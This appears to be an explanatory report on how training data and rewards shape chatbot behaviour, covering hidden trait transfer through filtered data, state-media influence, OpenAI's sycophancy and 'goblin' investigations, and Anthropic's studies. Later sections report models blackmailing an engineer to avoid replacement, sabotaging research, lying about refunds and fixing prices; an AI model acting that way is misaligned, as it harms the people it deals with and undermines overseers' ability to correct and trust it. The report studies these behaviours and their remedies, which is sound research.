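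*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes experiments in which the team selected a tenth of a standard preference dataset and removed examples directly related to the target trait. One student model, asked about budgeting, warned of "the elephant in the bushes". Other target traits were replying in a foreign language after training only on English examples, and answering like a despotic ruler.

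The other method, phantom transfer, has a teacher rewrite ordinary data. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a favourable view of a target, such as Ronald Reagan or Catholicism, and had it answer everyday instructions briefly. They then removed every answer that a keyword filter or a language model flagged as referring to the target. Students trained on the rest still named the target as a favourite far more often than students trained on the same teacher's neutral answers.

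The text seems to contain faint clues, so this probably isn't subliminal learning in the strict sense. A later filter caught one answer, from a teacher with a favourable view of the United Kingdom, that listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the answers meant to promote Catholicism. When they generated the data again and filtered it with a stronger model, students trained at the lowest LoRA rank named Catholicism about half as often. Much of the effect may therefore come from ordinary associations between words that were too weak for the first filter to catch.

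### Which effects cross between model families

If clues in the wording pass on the trait, they should affect any model that has learned the same associations, whereas the argument from a shared starting point gives no reason to expect the trait to pass to an unrelated model. The results mostly fit this distinction.

| Training data | Student built on the teacher's base model | Student from another model family |
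|---|---|---|
| Number lists from OpenAI models (Cloud and colleagues) | Reliable effect | Near zero in Qwen |
| A million number lists from Qwen (Feng and colleagues) | Names the cat in 57% to 80% of answers | Llama names the cat in a few percent |
| Number lists from small models (Tang and colleagues) | 97% of Pythia runs beat every control, by a median of 35 points | 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo do so, by a median of 2.5 points |
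| Selected preference pairs (Aden-Ali and colleagues) | Effect found | Effect found |
| Filtered answers from Gemma 3 (Draganov and colleagues) | Effect found | Llama and Qwen name the target in 12% to 96% of answers |

Tang and colleagues' medians cover only the runs that beat every control. Their results contradict the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that a shared starting point is required, but the effect was usually far weaker without one. In Pythia, the strongest effects between different models tended to appear only after so much training that the student became worse at predicting ordinary text.

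The success of logit-linear selection across model families is harder to explain by clues in the wording alone, because the team removed examples related to the target. Aden-Ali and colleagues theorise that different models represent prompts and replies in similar ways, so a pair that leans towards a trait in one model tends to do so in another. But when Ye and colleagues used both methods to build part of their collection, the methods worked better for preferences than for more open-ended behaviour.

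### What reading the data can miss

These experiments show how hard it can be to tell where training data came from. A reader can't tell from a list of numbers which model wrote it, let alone what system prompt that model had. Longer text isn't necessarily easier to check. Draganov and colleagues told a language model exactly how they had made their data and which target to look for, and it flagged at most 5.8% of the examples. After another model had paraphrased every answer in the Reagan dataset, GPT-4.1 trained on it still named Reagan in 60% of its answers, compared with 80% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data.

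A complete record of who wrote each training example may not be enough to trace a trait to its source. In logit-linear selection, the choice of examples passes on the trait, so the record would also have to include which model chose them and under what instructions. This matters for ordinary chatbots because developers often use models to grade and select training data, as Ai2 did with GPT-4.1 for OLMo 3.

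In another common form of distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, so a record of authorship would list only the student. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, with text screened for references to bears. Most of the signal seems to have come from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, which filtering the text couldn't have removed. Leaving those names out of the training calculation greatly reduced the effect in the models where the team tried it.

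The number experiments are fairly reassuring for companies that train on a rival's chatbot, because the two models rarely share a base model. The new model can still pick up more obvious traces from the text, such as a mistaken claim about who made it. Hidden traits are probably a greater risk when a company trains a new chatbot on replies from an older one built on the same base model.

Examining a dataset as a whole may reveal a hidden trait better than reading single examples. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt expressing what the data teaches. The team used logit-linear selection to choose 25,000 preference pairs from 740,000, targeting either flattery or misalignment. SALVE recovered prompts that reflected the hidden trait, even when the student was not the model used to select the pairs.

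## Studies comparing the political content of training text with chatbot answers

Political opinions are easier to look for in training data than signals hidden in lists of numbers, because readers can recognise them. Researchers can measure the politics of a text collection and of a model's answers, then check whether they match. This method needs no new training, so it works on real datasets and, in part, on commercial chatbots. However, data and answers can match for reasons other than training.

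### Left and right in open datasets

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared three open models with the text they were trained on. They chose OLMo 3 7B, Falcon2 11B and Pythia 12B because the three share no training datasets. They took between 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each of six datasets, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, then labelled every document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

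| Dataset | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3 pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3 midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2 pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Dolci Instruct SFT | OLMo 3 supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| Dolci Instruct DPO | OLMo 3 preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

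Over 93% of the documents in each dataset were neutral, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The true imbalance may be larger, because when tested on news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones. A cruder count, based on the known leanings of news outlets, also found more left-leaning than right-leaning content in the three datasets where the team tried it.

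The fine-tuning conversations contain the least right-leaning text. GPT-4.1 wrote many of the replies in them, so some of the imbalance may come from that model's own slant.

To compare datasets with models, Ceron and colleagues used eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and environmental protection. GPT-5.4 mini decided whether each political document supported or opposed a position on each issue. If *S* documents support a position and *O* oppose it, the dataset's stance is

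(*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*)

so 300 documents in favour and 100 against give +0.5. For the models, the team used 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries, such as one in favour of free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement to the model in 72 versions, 30 times each, and averaged the answers on the same scale from −1 to +1.

Across seven pairings of a model with a dataset used to train it, the correlation between their stances on the eight issues averaged 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. The correlations ranged from 0.91 to 0.96 for the OLMo 3 pairings, and Falcon2's was 0.88. Pythia's was only 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.93, partly because it gave so many invalid answers.

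### How much eight issues can show

Eight points are few for a correlation, and even Falcon2's interval runs from 0.46 to 0.98. A larger problem is that the four pretraining and midtraining datasets have nearly the same politics. Their stances correlate with one another at 0.96 on average. Suppose a model correlates at 0.92 with its own dataset, and that dataset correlates at 0.96 with another. The model's correlation with the other dataset then can't be lower than

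0.92 × 0.96 − √[(1 − 0.92²)(1 − 0.96²)] ≈ 0.77

OLMo 3's answers would therefore resemble Falcon2's training data quite closely, even though OLMo 3 was not trained on it. The study gives good evidence that models' answers share the political leaning of English web text, but much weaker evidence that each model's opinions come from its own dataset. To test that, researchers would need models trained on datasets with clearly different politics, and would have to check whether each model's answers match its own dataset.

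The automated labels add some uncertainty, because about 23% of the stances that GPT-5.4 mini reported were wrong when the team checked them against 200 hand-labelled documents. Random mistakes would usually weaken a correlation. But GPT-5.4 mini is itself a chatbot, and if it tends to read neutral documents as supporting positions that chatbots favour, its mistakes would strengthen it.

The results suggest that the political slant begins in pretraining, although base models answer political questions inconsistently. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the finished versions, and the correlation rose only from 0.91 after midtraining to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning. Ceron and colleagues didn't change any training data, and they describe their results as associations, not proof of cause.

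### Tracing Chinese state media

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies to try to get closer to establishing causation. Most of them address a gap left by the ones before.

They first checked whether text from the Chinese state reaches training data. They gathered about 531,000 newspaper articles that appear to follow scripts from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought. They call both sets state-coordinated media. They then searched for overlaps in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models.

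Their measure compares sequences of five words. If no sequence repeats within a document, the similarity of two documents is

shared sequences / √(*m* × *n*)

where *m* and *n* are the numbers of sequences in each. A web page with 1,000 sequences and an article with 250 that have 100 in common score 100/500, or 0.2, which was the cut-off for a match. Two research assistants looked at pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 and judged that 86% and 95% of them, respectively, involved copying from each other or from a common source.

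About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among pages that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the match rate ranged from 3% to 24%, while rates for pages about football or the weather were near the average. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the copied text.

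Waight and colleagues point out that there are 41 times as many matches as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. This ratio compares text copied anywhere on the web with pages on a single site. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12, which is still large.

CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what they train on. The team therefore gave five of the companies' models the first half of 20-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and checked whether they could supply the rest. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for phrases typical of other Chinese web text. A completion counted even if it differed from the original by almost 40%. The state-media phrases were less predictable than the others, so lucky guesses probably don't explain the result. The wording was therefore very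 likely in the training data, but the models could have learned it from a foreign newspaper that quoted a Chinese official.

### Training on scripted news

Text can be in the training data without changing what a model says about politics. To test its effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They made three versions:

- One trained on news that the government had scripted.
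- One trained on other state-controlled news, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length.
- One trained on general Chinese web text of similar length, without the state-coordinated documents.

The team trained each version on up to 64,000 documents and saved a copy after every 6,400. They fine-tuned every copy the same way in English, then asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a model trained without the extra Chinese text.

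After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's new answer was more favourable than its original one almost 80% of the time. The other two versions also moved in this direction, but less. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 general web documents answered yes. The version trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

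The matched news is the most useful comparison because it covers similar events and also comes from state-controlled outlets. Its smaller effect suggests that the scripts influence answers through more than their subject or language. The general web text made answers more favourable without the scripted articles, so part of the shift has another source.

The 80% figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, but it is a poor guide to how much they changed. The experiment also probably exaggerates the effect on a commercial model. The scripted articles came last in pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and Llama 2's training data contained little other Chinese text to dilute them. A repeat with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results, but the scripted articles came last in that test too.

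There was also some effect when prompts were in other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many written characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text, and weaker in Korean. If commercial models work the same way, their answers should be more favorable to the Chinese government when a user writes in Chinese.

### The same question in two languages

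To test this prediction, Waight and colleagues asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell which prompt had produced each one. Nine research assistants compared answers from GPT-3.5. On questions about China, they chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, about what guessing would give.

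With language models as judges, the figure for China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The larger model in each pair showed the bigger difference. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favorably in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for Britain or the United States, so Chinese answers aren't simply more polite about every country.

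Researchers wrote those questions, and real users might ask different ones. The team got similar results when it repeated the comparison with 822 prompts from WildChat, the collection of real chatbot conversations, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All of them mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. In a sample of political requests from WildChat, half asked the chatbot to write something, often a school essay or a work document, and 30% asked for information or an opinion. A slant in the answers could therefore end up in text that users hand in as their own.

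The difference could have other explanations. People in China may write favourably about their government out of patriotism or fear, without copying any script. A model might also infer from the language that the user is Chinese and give answers likely to please them. Developers may also do less post-training in Chinese than in English, which would leave more of the pretraining text's slant in place.

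By contrast, GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, as more favourable to China than GPT-4o's own on 99% of the prompts, whether in English or Chinese. A slant this strong in both languages could come from the developer's choices or Chinese regulation as well as from the pretraining text, and comparing answers can't separate these causes.

### Press freedom in 37 countries

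China could be a special case, so Waight and colleagues looked at 37 other countries. They picked countries where at least 70% of the national language's speakers live, because one government's media policy can then affect most of the news in that language. They asked four GPT and Claude models about 134 questions on each country's politics, in the national language and in English, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

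The less free a country's press, the more often the answer in its own language was more favourable than the answer in English. In countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the national language were slightly more critical. The trend disappeared when the team asked about China and the United States in the same languages, so it doesn't come from some languages producing warmer answers in general. The original trend mostly held when the team compared against Spanish or Chinese instead of English.

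This comparison extends the finding to more countries but is weaker evidence about the mechanism. Countries with little press freedom tend to differ from others in wealth, in how much their citizens publish online and in how safe it is to criticise the government. A government can also tilt the text by removing criticism, but the experiment with Llama 2 tested only the effect of adding praise. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that none of their experiments can fully substitute for testing a commercial model trained without the effects of state control.

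In a small side study, Waight and colleagues looked at 41 national vaccine schedules and found signs that public health agencies also influence chatbot answers in their country's language. This suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to praise for governments. As with state media, the effect seemed to depend on whether one country accounts for most of the language's speakers.

### The repeat on current models

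Companies had retired most of the models in the paper by the time it came out, so the team repeated the phrase completion test, the Chinese and English comparison and the country comparison on newer ones. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. Press freedom therefore statistically accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries (the square of the correlation). The team's summary in Good Authority, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, shows the same pattern for GPT-5.5.

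Every current model the team tested was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the official phrases, but they completed more ordinary web phrases too, so this may only mean that larger models memorise more. The repeat makes it unlikely that the findings were a quirk of older models, but it used the same comparisons, so the alternative explanations remain as plausible as before.

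### State media in web collections

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text for training models. State media here includes independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, as well as outlets whose content a government controls, such as Russia's RT.

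In the English collection, controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. This sounds like a flood of propaganda, but state media as a whole fell from 0.36% of all pages to 0.19%. Multiplying these figures together, controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all pages to 0.18%, while independent ones fell from 0.22% to 0.01%. Li and colleagues attribute the sharp change since 2024 to publishers blocking the programs that collect web pages, which independent outlets did far more often. (They applied each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. With the 2022 classification, the controlled share rises from 33% to 82%.)

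State media matters more in languages with little text online. It supplies 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of the Turkmen and 7.8% of the Belarusian. A high share doesn't always mean government control, since independent broadcasters supply all of the 7.7% in Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian.

In Chinese the share is 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own sites, while Waight and colleagues counted copied text wherever it appeared. The two results are compatible, since only 12% of the copies were on known government or news sites, and those copies make up about 0.2% of all the Chinese documents.

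Li and colleagues also tested the effect of giving a model state media articles just before it answers. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, 720 questions about which countries 251 disputed territories belong to. For each question, a search system added articles from a collection of state media.

When the system retrieved only articles from the country associated with the question's language, the answers shifted towards that country's claims. The shift was largest with articles in English, which governments mostly write for foreign readers. Retrieving articles from all the countries that claimed a territory made the answers more consistent across languages, but they then agreed least with the reference answers. The reference answers came from Wikipedia, so lower agreement doesn't always mean an answer was false.

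Without any training on state media, this test produced the kind of difference between languages that Waight and colleagues found. Researchers who compare a commercial chatbot's answers in two languages therefore have to rule out web search before they can draw conclusions about training data. The effect could also favor one side in practice. To examine coverage of the war in Ukraine more closely, Li and colleagues used 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and only 4,066 from Ukrainian ones. The Russian articles describe Crimea as having rejoined Russia, while the Ukrainian ones describe Russia as having annexed it.

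### The Pravda dispute

In 2025, researchers disagreed about which of these routes Russian propaganda was taking into chatbots. Pravda is a network of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). In February of that year, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

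In March 2025, Sadeghi and Blachez of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. They mentioned both search results and the programs that collect web pages, so their claim covered both search and training. Others read the report as evidence about training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy, for example, wrote in *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* that the network's content ends up in the training data of major chatbots.

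At least some of the repeated claims were probably too new to have been in the chatbots' training data. According to The Decoder, the audit used 15 false stories that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. The latest stories were only weeks old when NewsGuard published its results on 6 March 2025, so a chatbot that repeated them had most likely found them by searching.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* A data void is a topic on which reliable sources have published little, so a search turns up mostly poor ones. On 22 April 2025, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, for a total of 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Links to a Pravda site appeared in 34 answers, or 8%, and only four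 of those used the link to support a false claim.

All of the links appeared in answers to narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and none in answers to broad ones, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would affect answers to all kinds of questions, and that data voids explain the pattern better.

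The links show that Copilot, which supplied most of them, was finding Pravda pages through search. But the pattern is weaker evidence against an effect through training. A false story that appears nowhere else has no competing text in the training data either, just as the trigger phrase that Souly and colleagues planted had none. Training on Pravda's articles could therefore also affect mainly the answers to narrow questions.

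The study also explains the links to Pravda sites better than it explains the false answers. Gemini never cited a Pravda site, yet it gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim. Those answers could have come from training, other websites or wrong guesses at yes-or-no questions.

The 33% and 5% figures aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different questions, chatbots and scoring. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. NewsGuard later reported a lower figure in its *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), where chatbots failed to counter Pravda's claims 24% of the time, including cases where they gave no answer. A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes a quick retest of two of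 NewsGuard's prompts, in which ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

The two explanations can both be true. Lawfare argues that some failures come from false stories spreading into gaps in coverage and others from deliberate attempts to corrupt chatbots. Sadeghi has since defined grooming by what AI systems "retrieve and synthesize", a definition that doesn't require any effect on training.

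Neither audit examined training data or compared the same chatbot with search on and off. That comparison would be fairly simple. If a false claim disappeared without search, the chatbot had probably found it on the web, and if it remained, training would be a more likely source. The result would also help developers choose a fix. They can block a chatbot's search tool from reading 150 websites, but removing what a model has already learned is much harder, and copies of the same stories on other sites could get past a filter on the next training set.

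## Developers' investigations of their own chatbots

Developers can inspect the training data, rewards and intermediate versions of their own chatbots, so they can look for causes that outsiders have to guess at. OpenAI and Anthropic have published several such investigations, which describe individual cases in detail but often have no comparison group.

### OpenAI's goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words were still uncommon enough that nobody was very worried.

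Mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they clustered. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT replies but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". Compared with the rest of ChatGPT, the number of mentions per reply was higher by a factor of

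(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

If the model had picked up a trend from the internet, its mentions of goblins would probably have been spread more evenly. The system prompt explains part of the unevenness, since a model told to be playful may bring up goblins without any special training. But mentions had increased from one release to the next, so OpenAI suspected that the training for the personality was contributing.

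During reinforcement learning, one reward was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare replies to the same task that did and didn't contain "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the Nerdy reward tended to score the replies with these words higher. A reward with no such bias would do so in about half. An audit would need at least 21 datasets to produce a figure of 76.2% (16 of 21), and even with 21, a result that high would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

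The audit doesn't show that the reward favoured the words themselves. Replies that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was meant to favour playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the same reply again would show whether the word itself raised the score. The distinction matters little for training, though, because training can also spread a trait that merely accompanies high scores.

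OpenAI applied this reward only to replies written under the Nerdy prompt. Yet as training went on, mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in replies without the prompt. If the share of Nerdy replies with a goblin had doubled from 4% to 8%, for example, the share of ordinary replies with one might have gone from 0.05% to 0.1%. (These figures are invented.)

As goblins appeared in more of the model's rollouts, some of those rollouts became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which probably strengthened the habit. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics, while most uses of "frog" were justified. Someone who started with this dataset could easily have blamed it for the whole problem and missed the reward's role.

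OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and mentions rose again compared with GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt to reduce mentions of goblins.

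The increase in GPT-5.5 is good evidence that the habit had become part of the model and didn't depend on the Nerdy prompt. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had also trained otherwise identical models with and without the Nerdy reward and published the difference. It is also unclear why the model first used goblin metaphors, which it must have done occasionally for the reward to favour them.

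### GPT-4o and user ratings

A year earlier, a different reward had caused a more serious problem. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI gave its explanation on 2 May 2025 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings can favour agreeable replies, so they had probably added to the flattery.

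An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.5 from user ratings, while a flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Changing only the weight of the ratings is enough to make training favor the flattering reply.

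OpenAI's tests before the release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. The user trial was a poor safeguard against sycophancy because, like the new reward, it relied on whether users liked the replies.

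The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI had changed several things at once and didn't publish separate results for each, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. Searching the training text probably wouldn't settle it either, because a thumbs-up contains no flattering words for a model to copy.

### Business training and dishonesty in Claude

Anthropic traced dishonesty in one of its models to training meant to improve the model's skills. The evidence that outsiders can see comes mainly from a test in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes how the model sets prices, orders stock and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Andon Labs, which created the test, saw Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview lie about paying refunds, fix prices with competitors and use their control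 of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often, and showed none of the other behaviours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, the test report released with the model, gives a reason for the improvement. Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding adversarial agents, but left this training out of Opus 4.8 after finding that it "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty".

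The removal made Opus 4.8 easier to cheat and worse at bargaining. It sent roughly 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including over $9,000 for a "membership" offer in one run. Opus 4.7 also talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Practising against cheats may teach a model both to spot bluffs and to bluff, so removing that practice may remove both skills.

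Missing training doesn't explain all of the lost business. When Andon Labs reduced the amount of reasoning that Opus 4.8 wrote before acting, the model did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At the highest setting, it wrote about five times as much reasoning and had to compress its record of earlier events more than twice as often, so it may have lost details of those events.

Better conduct in the simulation also doesn't necessarily mean the model had become more ethical. When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical deal, its reasoning was usually about the possible consequences. It rejected one offer to raise prices together as "risky and probably against the rules". It was also often aware that the business was a simulation.

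There is some evidence that Opus 4.8 is more honest outside the game. Anthropic reported at launch that it was about four times less likely than its predecessor to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. But the two models may differ in many other ways, so this improvement can't be credited to the removal of the business training alone. The system card's short passage on that training gives no rates and doesn't describe the comparison behind the finding.

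Dishonest bargaining returned in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published less than two weeks later. Claude Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Claude Opus 5 also invented competitors' quotes, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

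Anthropic wrote in the Opus 4.8 system card that it was working on new training to improve business skills without harming the model's ethics. Either that training didn't fully work on Fable 5 and Opus 5, or they didn't receive it and dishonest bargaining must have at least one other source.

### Three hypotheses about blackmail

Anthropic's most detailed published investigation concerns a test from 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional firm and gave it access to emails showing that another AI system was about to replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time, and models from other companies sometimes behaved similarly.

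A longer, more technical account comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*. They began with three hypotheses:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless was accidentally encouraging this behaviour.
- Something the model had learned elsewhere in post-training, such as in training for skills, was spreading to these situations.
- Safety training had left a gap, and in that gap the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

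Anthropic's researchers now think the third explanation is largely right. When the company trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of its safety data consisted of ordinary chats. In the blackmail test, the model acts on its own and uses tools such as email, a kind of situation its safety training had barely covered.

One experiment supports the idea of a gap fairly directly. The team took training chats with harmful requests and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied system prompts. The users' requests stayed the same and the tools were never useful, but the model still improved somewhat faster on the misalignment tests when its training included these altered chats.

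In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a scenario in which an AI could sabotage cancer research, and varied the AI's name. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. They conclude that safety training had shaped the Claude character in particular, and that the model behaved worse when it detached from that character. This fits the theory of persona selection, but misalignment was still quite high under the name Claude, so detachment from the character can't be the only cause.

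There is reasonably good evidence against the first hypothesis. When Anthropic ran a small version of its safety training on a smaller model, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell slightly before levelling off, so the training wasn't making the problem worse, though it wasn't fixing it either.

The second hypothesis is harder to dismiss. The small version focused on safety data, so it is weak evidence about training in coding or other skills. The team also ran reinforcement learning from several starting points and saw alignment improve, but those tasks were also aimed at harmlessness. Practice at a skill did contribute to dishonesty in the business training of Opus 4.7, which shows that the mechanism is real, but that model came later, so its training can't explain the blackmail.

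### Stories about good AI, and advice for people

If the model was falling back on expectations from pretraining, changing those expectations should improve its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues had a base model write stories about AI characters who act in line with Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should think and behave. The stories were plainly fiction and not specifically about blackmail. The team trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on a general set of chats, and compared it with a model trained only on the chats. Training on the stories significantly reduced misaligned behaviour.

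A later set of about 12,000 stories described the characters' thoughts and feelings as well as their actions. In many of them, an AI gets through a difficult conversation calmly. Adding these stories to other training documents reduced blackmail and other misaligned behaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories' focus on the AI's decisions may explain why they worked better than the fiction Tice and colleagues tried. But Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure the psychological content matters, and think any stories about kind, ethical AI might be enough.

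In the largest reduction they report from training on documents, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. The model had trained on stories and also on many documents about the constitution, written to look like blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, so the stories alone do not account for the drop. In related runs, blackmail kept falling as the collection grew to 350 million tokens.

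The team also tried the more obvious remedy, training on situations like the tests. They gave the model thousands of scenarios in which an AI could use unethical means to reach its goal, and kept for training only the replies in which it didn't use them. The table shows the average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests: blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned behaviour |
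|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good conduct with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The team added instructions to the system prompt so that the model would write replies with ethical reasoning, then removed the instructions before training on those replies. In one version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about its uncertainty. With or without these instructions, the model turned down the unethical option in every training example. The replies differed mainly in how much they discussed the reasons, which seems to explain most of the difference in results after training.

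The advice dataset is the most surprising, because its subject is so different from that of the tests. The model only advises a user who faces a dilemma. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to act on more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, asks why an earlier automated response caused a power cut, and suggests ways to speed up human decisions.

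The quality of the replies mattered more than their subject. In the last step of making the dataset, Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better. Without that step, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no added training. The two versions of the dataset would probably look the same if described only by topic and length, so the kind of training-content summary that the European Union and California require could miss the difference.

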